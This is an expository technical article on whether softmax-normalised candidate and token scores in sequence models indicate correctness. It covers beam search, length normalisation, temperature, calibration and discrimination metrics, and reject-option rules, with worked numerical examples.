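# Softmax-Normalised Candidate Scores as a Sign of Correctness in Sequence Models

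## Candidate lists, scores and what it means for a confidence score to work

Sequence models, such as speech recognisers, machine translation systems and large language models, build their output as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can usually produce several candidate outputs for the same input, each with a score, and engineers often want to use the scores to judge whether the top candidate is correct. One common method passes the scores through a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Engineers then treat a share near one for the top candidate as a sign that it is right, and an even spread as a sign that it may be wrong.

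*SAGE* (Nikolakopoulos, Kaul and colleagues, 2023) describes an Amazon model that reads a product's title and description and fills in missing catalogue entries such as material or shape. The model generates two candidate values, applies a softmax to their scores and uses the higher-scoring candidate's share as its confidence. To decide which values to accept, the researchers looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 96% of the accepted values agreed with human auditors. At that standard, the model's average recall, the fraction of wanted entries it fills correctly, was about 85%.

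### How a whole output gets a score

At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. A softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which the numbers 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

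P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of many token probabilities is usually very small. Two hundred tokens at a probability of 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and a few thousand give a number too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This keeps the outputs in the same order, because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and the more probable output has the log-probability closer to zero.

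Longer outputs get lower scores simply because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers therefore often use the geometric mean per token instead of the full product. As a result, two systems that report a "sequence probability" may be reporting different quantities.

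### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

The system also needs a rule for choosing an output from the probabilities. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes a two-word clip, and its first token can be "I" (probability 0.5), "ice" (0.4) or "eyes" (0.1). The table lists every possible output, with made-up probabilities for the second token.

| First token | Second token | Sequence probability | Log-probability |
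|---|---|---|---|
| ice (0.4) | cream (0.9) | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| I (0.5) | scream (0.6) | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| I (0.5) | see (0.4) | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| eyes (0.1) | gleam (1.0) | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| ice (0.4) | cold (0.1) | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it picks "I" and then "scream", a sequence with probability 0.30. It misses "ice cream", which has probability 0.36, because that sequence starts with the second most probable token.

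Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, "ice cream" comes out 36% of the time and "eyes gleam" 10%. A few runs give a list of outputs, usually with repeats.

*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) describes standard beam search, in which the decoder holds K partial outputs, extends each with its K most probable next tokens, scores the K × K results by their summed log-probabilities and keeps the best K. In an example with K = 2, the first step keeps "I" and "ice" and drops "eyes". The second step compares "I scream", "I see", "ice cream" and "ice cold", and keeps "ice cream" (−1.02) and "I scream" (−1.20). These two, in that order, are the candidate list, which the speech and translation literature also calls an N-best list.

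Beam search suits tasks where the input tightly constrains the output, especially translation. Chat systems mostly use sampling, since people prefer the more varied text. The choice matters for confidence because beam search always returns distinct strings, whereas sampling can return the same string several times. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per trivia question from a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, and found that 30–50% of the samples were duplicates when the answers were short. Repeats are informative because a string that recurs often is one the model gives high probability. But ten samples give only a rough estimate of that probability, while beam search computes it directly for each string it finds.

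There are now two softmaxes, one over the vocabulary at each step and one over the finished candidates. In the example, the token "ice" has a probability of only 0.4 although it begins the best sequence. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) points out that, in speech recognisers in general, a token that ranks r-th at its step cannot have a probability above 1/r, so a correct token that beam search picks up from second or third place always looks doubtful when judged alone. From here on, "softmax" means the one over candidates unless the text specifies tokens.

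Candidate lists and scores can also come from other sources. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) covers rerankers, which rescore an existing list, and majority voting, which samples many solutions and counts how many end in each answer. In a multiple-choice or classification task, the permitted answers are the list, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) normalises the model's probabilities over such a set to get a confidence. A reranker's score need not be a log-probability. An answer's share of the votes is already normalised, but it is coarse, since with five samples it can only change in steps of a fifth. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason not to read agreement as a literal probability.

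### The softmax over a list and the intuition behind it

For a list of K candidates with scores s₁ to s_K, the softmax gives candidate i the share

share_i = exp(s_i / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(s_K / T)]

where T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the shares when it is high and that stays at 1 here. When the scores are log-probabilities, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and each share is just the candidate's probability divided by the total for the list. "Ice cream" gets 0.36 / 0.66, or about 0.55, and "I scream" about 0.45. (The total of 0.66 is the list mass; the remaining 0.34 belongs to outputs that are not on the list.) Fadeeva and colleagues use the same normalisation to weight their beam candidates.

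A split of 0.55 to 0.45 looks like doubt. If the recogniser had given "ice cream" 0.60 and the runner-up 0.01, the top share would have been 0.98, and most people would trust the transcript more. Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, reason that a model with low confidence spreads its probability over several outputs, while a confident one concentrates it on its prediction.

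They also tested this on German–English translation, using the token probabilities of the single output rather than a candidate list. Each translation's confidence score was its lowest token probability. The 10% of sentences with the lowest confidence contained 17.66% of the sentences with errors, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. Since about 40% of all sentences had an error, even a perfect score could have found only about 25% of the sentences with errors in a tenth of the data. The improvement over chance was therefore roughly half the largest possible.

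### What counts as correct

In speech recognition the right answer is what the speaker said, so Niehues and Pham could compare the recogniser's words with a transcript and mark each one as right or wrong. Outputs in other tasks can also be marked as either correct or incorrect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list exact match with a reference in question answering, unit tests for code, and a check of the final answer in mathematics.

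The quality of a translation or summary is a matter of degree, and a sentence can have many good translations. Researchers score such outputs with measures like BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference, or COMET, a trained model that predicts a human rating. To count errors, they have to choose a cut-off score, and the choice is partly arbitrary. If the cut-off is 0.80, a translation that scores 0.79 is an error and one that scores 0.81 is a success, though few readers could tell them apart. Alternatively, researchers can skip the cut-off and test whether confidence rises with quality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the definitions of both confidence and correctness as an open problem for open-ended text, where very different answers may all be acceptable.

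### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are correct, so that, for example, 80% of outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. It discriminates well if correct outputs get higher scores than incorrect ones, whatever the exact values.

Suppose six of ten outputs are correct. Score A gives every output 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the four errors from the correct outputs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant of 0.6 to make this point. Score B gives the six correct outputs 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.95. These scores are far too high, and a user who believed them would expect almost no errors, but a threshold of 0.97 separates all the correct outputs from the wrong ones.

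SAGE's confidence resembles score B. The published formula exponentiates probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of log-probabilities. If the formula is read literally, the winner's share with two candidates cannot exceed e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, so the share cannot represent a 96% chance of being right. Thresholding can still work, because the researchers chose the cut-off from audited examples and needed only the order of the scores.

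The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |fraction correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Score A has an ECE of 0, which is perfect. With ten equal bins from 0 to 1, all of score B's outputs fall in the top bin, and its ECE is |0.6 − 0.974| = 0.374. Narrower bins that separate 0.95 from 0.99 would raise it to 0.386. The difference is small here, but it illustrates Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's complaint that reported values depend on binning choices that few papers justify.

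The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often one would win a bet on the correct output. Score A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, and score B has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged.

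Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models answering factual questions and found that most AUROCs fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) works with graded quality as well as the yes-or-no labels that AUROC needs. It discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The ratio is the gain over random discarding, divided by the gain from an ideal order that discards the worst outputs first. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which applies PRR to systems that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, explains that a value of 1 matches the ideal order, 0 is no better than random,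 and a negative value is worse than random.

In practice, as in toy examples, one confidence score can be better calibrated than another but discriminate less well. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence scores for a small Llama model. On grade-school mathematics problems, confidence from sequence probability had an ECE of 0.104 and an AUROC of 0.838. A method that also used agreement among repeated samples improved calibration, lowering the ECE to 0.081, but worsened discrimination, lowering the AUROC to 0.786. The ECE figures deserve some caution because the researchers first rescaled both scores to fit the range from 0 to 1 across the test set, and a different rescaling would have given a different ECE.

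A score that works on one task may fail on another. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software toolkit and benchmark for such scores, includes results for plain sequence probability with a seven-billion-parameter language model. When output quality was measured by word overlap with the reference, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) was 0.66 on simple reasoning questions, 0.32 on German–English translation and 0.01 on one-sentence news summaries. On the summaries, discarding the outputs with the lowest probability was therefore about as useful as discarding outputs at random.

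## What the softmax over a list computes, and how to measure its peak

Suppose a speech recogniser returns three six-token candidate transcripts for one clip, with log-probabilities of −1.2, −3.5 and −4.1. A softmax over these scores gives the top candidate a share of 0.87. Dividing the original scores by the number of tokens before the softmax gives it a share of 0.44. Applying the softmax to the raw probabilities instead of their logarithms gives it a share of 0.40. All three formulas appear in published work, so a "softmax confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

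### The share as a conditional probability

Exponentiating the summed log-probabilities gives probabilities of 0.301, 0.030 and 0.017, which add up to a list mass of 0.348.

The probability of an event A on condition that B happens is P(A and B) / P(B). Let A be "the output is candidate i" and B be "the output is somewhere in the list L". Candidate i is in the list, so A and B happen together whenever A happens. Two different strings can't both be the output, so P(B) is the sum of the candidates' probabilities. This gives

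P(Y = yᵢ | Y in L, x) = P(yᵢ | x) / [P(y₁ | x) + … + P(y_K | x)] = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]

which is the softmax at temperature 1. In the example it is 0.301 / 0.348, or 0.87. The top share is therefore the model's probability for the top candidate, given that the output is one of the three.

The derivation assumes that the candidates are distinct. Beam search guarantees this, but sampling doesn't. If a sampled list contained the top transcript twice and the engineer kept both copies, their combined share would be 0.93 instead of 0.87, even though the model's probabilities had not changed.

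Beam search returns each string once, however probable it is, so researchers also use the shares as weights when they average a quantity over the list. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, weight beam candidates this way to estimate how uncertain a translation or speech model is. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that equal weights would overemphasise the improbable outputs. In the example, equal weights would give the third transcript 0.33, although its share is 0.05.

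The share also refers to the model's own probabilities, which can differ from how often a deployed system produces each string. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total and rescales them to add up to one. Take the earlier example, in which "ice cream" has probability 0.36 and "I scream" 0.30, and set the total at 0.6. At the first step the sampler keeps "I" and "ice", with rescaled probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. It then keeps only "scream" after "I" and only "cream" after "ice", so it produces "I scream" 56% of the time. The order of the two strings reverses because they are rescaled by different factors. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) treats the restricted sampler's probabilities as proportional to the model's, which would preserve the order but holds only when every sequence is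 rescaled by the same factor.

Lin and colleagues also ask what a sequence probability measures. Strictly, it is the model's estimate of how likely this exact string is to follow the input, given the training data. An oddly worded correct answer can therefore get a low probability, which also lowers its share in a list.

### What the normalisation removes

Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the shares unchanged. Each exponential gains a factor of exp(c), and the factor cancels:

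exp(sᵢ + c) / Σ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(sᵢ) / [exp(c) Σ exp(sⱼ)] = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −11.2, −13.5 and −14.1. The top share is still 0.87, but the list mass drops from 0.348 to about 0.000016. The model gave the three transcripts about a third of its total probability in the original list, and now it gives them almost none. This difference shows up in the list mass but not in the shares. A very low mass may mean that the search missed a better transcript.

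Adding the same amount to every next-token score also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks how a language model's token scores change during reasoning, subtracts the average score at each step before comparing steps. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, as useful information, and attributes the poor performance of probability-based confidence scores to its loss. Its method takes the largest raw token scores, sets negative ones to zero and uses their sum as the amount of evidence behind a prediction.

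Raw token scores have no fixed zero point, since a network that added 5 to all of them would make the same predictions. Each model has to be tested to see whether the level of its scores carries any information. A sequence log-probability, however, has a fixed meaning, and an engineer can recover the level that normalising removes by adding up the candidates' probabilities beforehand.

### Why engineers divide by length

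Summed log-probabilities fall as outputs get longer, so a long candidate can score lower than a short one even if each of its tokens is more probable. Suppose one candidate has two tokens and a total log-probability of −2.0, and another has six tokens and a total of −2.4. The softmax over these totals gives the short candidate a share of 0.60. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives averages of −1.0 and −0.4, and the softmax over these gives the long candidate a share of 0.65.

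Dividing a candidate's summed log-likelihood by its number of tokens can improve the choice of output. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), a recogniser that chose among eight beams by the undivided sum had a word error rate of 5.84% on clean speech and 18.48% on harder recordings. Division reduced these to 5.28% and 18.41%.

Length also distorts comparisons between inputs. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) took random samples of 2,000 items from translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets, and fitted straight lines relating several uncertainty scores to output length. With summed log-probabilities, a small Llama model looked less certain the longer its output was. Averaging per token overcorrected for this, making longer outputs look more certain.

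Whether such a trend is an error depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues found that translation quality hardly varied with length, so the trend there was spurious. Longer solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were wrong more often, and longer news summaries were slightly better. Their correction subtracts the fitted line from the uncertainty score. For mathematics and summaries, it then restores the part of the trend that matches a real change in quality. This step requires reference answers.

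This helps to explain a result in *TokUR* (2025), which tested methods for detecting incorrect reasoning on three sets of mathematics problems. Dividing the log-likelihood by length consistently lowered its AUROC. A score based on length alone, which rated shorter solutions as more trustworthy, was competitive with the proper confidence scores. On these problems, the bias of summed scores against long outputs happened to help detect errors.

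These experiments scored single outputs, but length affects a share within a list differently. Suppose the three transcripts all began with the same six extra tokens, which had a combined log-probability of −3. Every summed score would fall by 3, but the top share from summed scores would still be 0.87 because the softmax cancels a shared constant. Averaging would divide each sum by 12 instead of 6, which would halve the gaps between candidates and lower the top share from 0.44 to 0.38. If the candidates have similar lengths, length therefore affects shares from summed scores less than it might seem. Averaging adds its own length effect, because the same disagreement between candidates counts for less in a longer output.

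### What averaging does to the meaning

When all candidates have the same length n, averaging has the same effect as setting the temperature to n. In the example, averaging gives the shares at T = 6. When lengths differ, each candidate in effect has its own temperature, so the winner can change.

After length normalisation, a candidate's share is no longer a conditional probability. It is proportional to the candidate's geometric mean probability per token, and the model doesn't produce outputs at those rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) states this about its own score. Several of its theorems assume the probabilities under which the model samples its responses, so they don't apply after normalisation. Still, normalisation barely changed the score's performance on short answers to questions about images,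 and the normalised version did best of all the methods compared on long-form answers.

*Seek Before You Move* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building and write out their next move as text. The agents phrase the same move in different numbers of words, so the researchers score each permitted action by its average log-likelihood per token. They then apply a softmax over the actions and use the margin as the agent's confidence. They took 100 failed runs, found where each first left the route and compared that stretch with the matching stretch of an expert's route. For all three agents, confidence was similar in both. The averaging may have narrowed every margin, but it applied equally to both stretches, so it doesn't by itself explain why confidence was no lower where the agents went wrong.

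### Raw probabilities in the exponent, and Amazon's SAGE

The third calculation applies the exponential to the probabilities 0.301, 0.030 and 0.017. The instruction "apply a softmax to the candidates" can also mean this, although the probabilities are already positive and could simply be divided by their total. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their exponentials lie between 1 and e (about 2.72), so with three candidates the top share always falls between 0.33 and 0.58. The example's 0.40 is a middling value in that narrow range, and reading it as a 40% chance would be a mistake.

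Amazon's SAGE, the model that fills in missing product details, has a published formula of this kind with two beams:

confidence = exp(p₁) / [exp(p₁) + exp(p₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(p₁ − p₂))]

The confidence depends only on the lead p₁ − p₂, which lies between 0 and 1, so the confidence lies between 0.50 and 0.73. (The paper may be using p loosely for log-probabilities, in which case the 0.73 ceiling disappears.) If p does mean probability, a tuned threshold still works because the confidence always rises with the lead. Accepting every value with confidence above 0.60 is the same as accepting every value whose raw probability leads by more than 0.405.

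But SAGE's formula also ranks inputs differently, because it depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while the usual softmax over log-probabilities depends on their ratio. If one product's candidates have probabilities 0.50 and 0.10 and another's have 0.05 and 0.001, the usual softmax gives top shares of 0.83 and 0.98 and ranks the second product higher. SAGE's formula gives 0.60 and 0.51, which reverses the order. It keeps some of the absolute level that the usual softmax discards, and it penalises long values, whose probabilities are all small.

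Nikolakopoulos and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each combination of product type, attribute and country, which should limit the effect of differences in length. They also required at least 30 accepted values per combination. SAGE met the 96% standard for 95.78% of the combinations, and classifiers built separately for each combination met it for 88.62%. Average recall was 84.86% for SAGE and 70.42% for the classifiers.

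The 96% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked each threshold on the same audited products that they used to measure precision, and 30 values is a small sample. If the true precision at some threshold were 90%, a sample of 30 would still contain at most one error, and so pass, about 18% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one of them passes by chance.

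### Measures of how peaked a list is

The top share is the most common measure of a peak. Others include the margin, which is the top share minus the second-highest, and the ratio, which is the top share divided by the second-highest. The logarithm of the ratio is the log-odds between the two leading candidates. At T = 1 this equals the gap between their scores, here 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. Entropy and the sum of squares also measure the peak, but use every share in the list.

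The table gives their values for the three transcripts, using summed log-probabilities, and for two invented lists. List A has shares of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. List B has one share of 0.40 and five of 0.12.

| Measure | Definition | Transcripts | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | share₁ | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Margin | share₁ − share₂ | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Ratio | share₁ / share₂ | 10.0 | 1.04 | 3.33 |
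| Log-odds | log(share₁ / share₂) | 2.30 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Entropy | −Σ share × log(share) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.64 |
| Sum of squares | Σ share² | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Entropy is 0 when one candidate has a share of 1 and log K when all K shares are equal, so lower values mean a more peaked list. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws, made in proportion to the shares, pick the same candidate. It ranges from 1/K to 1.

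Which of the two invented lists is more peaked depends on the measure. List A has the larger top share, the lower entropy and the larger sum of squares. List B has the larger margin and ratio because its leader is well ahead of every other candidate, whereas the top two candidates in list A are nearly tied. Which property matters depends on the task, and experiments on ratios and on how thin a list's tail is are relevant to that choice.

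The top share and the margin also depend on the number of candidates. Suppose the recogniser returned seven more transcripts, each with a log-probability of −4.2. The top share would fall from 0.87 to 0.66 and the margin from 0.78 to 0.60, but the ratio would stay at 10. If an engineer tunes a threshold on the top share with three beams, that threshold is therefore wrong for ten beams.

The top share has theoretical support. If each share equalled the true chance that its candidate is correct, the top candidate would be right 50% of the time in list A and 40% in list B, so a system that could accept only one should accept A's. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite this as a long-known rule for deciding when to abstain. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, prove a version of it and stress that the shares must be right for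 each input, not just on average over all inputs with the same share.

Real models don't meet that condition, so we have to find the best measure by experiment. Cattelan and Silva compared the measures on 84 image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of 1,000 labels. They ordered the predictions by confidence, tracked the error rate among accepted predictions as the threshold rose, and scaled the result so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one. The table shows two of the classifiers. For the last column, they first tuned the temperature on 5,000 separate images.

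| Measure | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.184 | 0.440 | 0.196 |
| Margin | 0.190 | 0.382 | 0.196 |
| Log-odds | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.194 (no effect) |
| Entropy | 0.197 | 0.597 | 0.194 |
| Sum of squares | 0.186 | 0.449 | 0.196 |

On VGG16, an older network, the top share did best and the other measures were close behind. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, which is more accurate, the log-odds did far better than the others before tuning. Cattelan and Silva explain that some networks put too much probability on labels that are clearly wrong. This lowers the top share by amounts that have little to do with how close the leading labels are, but it doesn't affect the log-odds, which depends only on the top two. A list of three or five candidate strings has a much shorter tail than 1,000 labels, so the measures may well differ less there.

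In the figures for these two classifiers, the sum of squares did slightly worse than the top share at ranking predictions, although Tran and colleagues say it does better because it accounts for the whole list.

### Temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before normalising. For the three transcripts, the top share is 0.99 at T = 0.5, 0.87 at T = 1, 0.64 at T = 2 and 0.44 at T = 6, and it approaches 1/K as T grows. The top share is the model's conditional probability only at T = 1. Malinin and Gales use T to adjust how much the less probable candidates contribute to their uncertainty estimates.

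This temperature acts on finished candidates, so it is not interchangeable with a chat system's sampling temperature, which acts on each token. In the "ice cream" example, a list temperature of 0.5 gives "ice cream" a share of 0.59 against 0.41 for "I scream". A sampling temperature of 0.5 instead makes "I scream" the more frequent output, at 41% against 38%, because it strengthens the early lead of the token "I".

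Temperature clearly changes the numerical value of a confidence score, and therefore its calibration. Whether it also changes which inputs look more reliable depends on the number of candidates. Let gⱼ be the gap between the top score and the score of candidate j. Then

top share = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ / T)]

where the sum runs over all candidates except the top one. With two candidates there is a single gap, and the top share rises with that gap at every temperature. An input with a gap of 2 always looks more reliable than one with a gap of 1. The margin, entropy and sum of squares also depend only on this gap, so with two candidates all the measures put inputs in the same order. A system with two beams and a softmax over log-probabilities, for instance, would gain nothing in discrimination from a different temperature or a different measure.

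With three or more candidates, the order can change. Suppose the scores for one input, relative to its top score, are 0, −1 and −20, and those for another are 0, −1.8, −1.8 and −1.8. The first input has one candidate close to the top score, and the second has three that are further below it.

| Temperature | Scores 0, −1, −20 | Scores 0, −1.8, −1.8, −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

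At T = 1, the second input's three weaker rivals together reduce the leader's share more than the first input's single close rival does, so the first input has the higher top share. At T = 0.5, the distance to the nearest rival matters more, and the second input has the higher top share. The two top shares are equal at a temperature of about 0.73. As T approaches zero, ranking inputs by top share becomes the same as ranking them by the log-odds of their two leading candidates, which gives the same order at every temperature.

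The swap can also happen when the lists are the same length. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four labels each, whose top shares are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38 at T = 1. At T = 0.3 the second image moves ahead of the first, and at T = 3 the third moves ahead of the second. Tran and colleagues leave temperature scaling out of their comparison because they say it preserves the ranking across inputs, but that is guaranteed only when each list has two candidates.

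Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained three image classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but hardly changed how well the models chose which predictions to withhold. They conclude that temperature scaling can improve the ranking of predictions, but only to an inherently limited extent, and that larger gains require new information, for example from several separately trained models.

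The EfficientNet figures above are an exception. Tuning the temperature cut the top share's result from 0.440 to 0.196. When Cattelan and Silva instead chose the temperature by the standard method for calibration, the result fell only to 0.351. On VGG16 neither kind of tuning helped. An engineer with labelled examples can easily check whether tuning helps a given model, as long as the temperature is tuned for the task at hand.

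### Peaked lists and peaked tokens

So far we have discussed how probability is spread over whole candidates. Many confidence scores instead measure how it is spread over the next token at each step. Researchers call both distributions "peaked", but one can be much more peaked than the other for the same output.

Suppose a model generates a sentence of 20 tokens, giving 19 of them a probability of 0.99 but splitting evenly between "Tuesday" and "Thursday" for the other. The average probability of the chosen tokens is 0.97, which suggests high confidence. But the candidate list contains two sentences that differ only in the day, the word that matters, and each has a share of about 0.50.

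The softmax over a list can also be sharply peaked when every token distribution is fairly flat. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the best token has a probability of 0.3, the next best has 0.03, and the rest is spread over thousands of others. The best sequence is then ten times as probable as one that replaces a single token with the second choice. In a list of just these two, the best sequence gets a softmax score of 0.91, although its actual probability is about 3 in 100 billion.

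Some methods combine both views. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* trains a confidence model for speech recognisers on each token's rank at its step, the scores of the surrounding context and the scores of the leading alternatives. According to the paper, this may work less well when the decoder prunes aggressively, because little information about the alternatives remains.

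A prominent score based on tokens alone is self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. At each step it measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. It then averages over the n steps of the output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, and pᵢ(j) as the probability of token j at step i,

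self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Self-certainty is 0 if the model's distribution is uniform at every step, and it has no upper limit. Computing it doesn't require a list of candidates, and the result doesn't depend directly on which token the model chose at each step.

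The formula weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally, so it mainly reflects how unlikely the unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four, the probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give a value of 0.43. The probabilities 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005 give a higher value, 1.61, although the model is almost evenly split between two tokens. Self-certainty would therefore not reflect much of the doubt in the Tuesday–Thursday example, even at the step where the doubt arises.

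Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty by having a small Llama model write up to 64 responses to each of a set of mathematics questions and selecting the response with the highest confidence. The alternatives included average log-probability and token-level versions of entropy and the sum of squares. With more than 16 responses to choose from, the alternatives levelled off or got worse, while self-certainty kept improving. The alternatives also tended to give longer responses higher scores, in line with the overcorrection that Vashurin and colleagues measured, whereas self-certainty was little related to length. Average log-probability also often gave high confidence to responses that contained no answer, for instance because the model had started to repeat itself.

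When questions had a single right answer, agreement between responses was still a better guide than self-certainty. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the most self-certain of 64 responses was 56.7% accurate, against 48.0% for greedy decoding and 63.4% for a majority vote over the final answers. Giving more votes to the more self-certain responses raised the majority vote's accuracy slightly, to 64.1%. Voting is of no use for code, because two correct programs rarely match word for word, but self-certainty alone beat greedy decoding there with both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

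## Why a large gap should mean a correct output

In the three-transcript example, the top candidate has a share of 0.87 and leads the runner-up by 2.3 in log-probability. There are two arguments for trusting this candidate. The first is Bayesian and depends on interpreting the shares as probabilities. The second is a signal-and-noise argument, in which the scores of wrong candidates count as noise and the test is whether the leader's score stands out from them.

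### The Bayesian argument

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a speaker said the words y, given the recording x:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is how often people say y, P(x | y) is how likely y is to produce the sound x, and P(x) is how likely that sound is overall. The result is the posterior probability of y.

Suppose a model's probability for every string equals this true posterior, and the candidate list contains the only correct string. Each candidate's share is then its chance of being correct, so a top share of 0.87 means an 87% chance that the top transcript is right.

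If that holds, the best rule is to withhold every output whose top share is below a set threshold. This is known as Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Let q(x) be the chance that the top candidate for input x is correct, and suppose a wrong output has a loss of 1 and withholding an output has a loss of d. Giving the output has an expected loss of 1 − q(x), which is lower than d whenever q(x) is above 1 − d. The total loss is the sum over inputs, so choosing the lower expected loss for each input gives the lowest expected total. If a wrong transcript is ten times as bad as asking the speaker to repeat, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, so the transcript with a share of 0.87 would fall just below it and be withheld.

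Often nobody can quantify d. An engineer may instead need a model to answer 80% of inputs with as few errors as possible. Let A be the 80% of inputs with the highest q, let t be the lowest q in A, and let B be any other choice of 80%. The inputs that A and B share add the same number of expected errors to both. The remaining inputs are equal in number, but those in A have a q of at least t and those in B have a q of at most t, so A has no more expected errors than B.

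Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same kind of rule is optimal for three goals: minimising the total penalty, answering as many inputs as possible within a maximum error rate, and making as few errors as possible while answering a required fraction. Only the threshold and the treatment of inputs exactly on it differ. When there are many such inputs, the system may have to accept some at random. The proof also covers errors of different sizes, so a translation system would withhold the outputs with the highest expected loss of quality. They point out that the rule needs only a score that ranks inputs correctly.

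Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection behaviour alone, without labelled outputs. If the shares are true posteriors and the accepted outputs have an average top share of 0.95, about 5% of them should be wrong. If an audit finds that 15% are wrong, the shares were not the true posteriors.

Passing that check doesn't make the rule optimal, since a score that is the same for every input can also pass. Tran and colleagues call agreement on average weak calibration, and reserve strong calibration for a confidence that is right for each individual input. They also show that a good model can be far from the ideal order. One system that answered questions about video clips with sound was right over 77% of the time, but with top shares as the confidence, it could answer only about 14% of the questions at a 1% error rate. With a perfect order, it could have answered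 about 78% at the same error rate.

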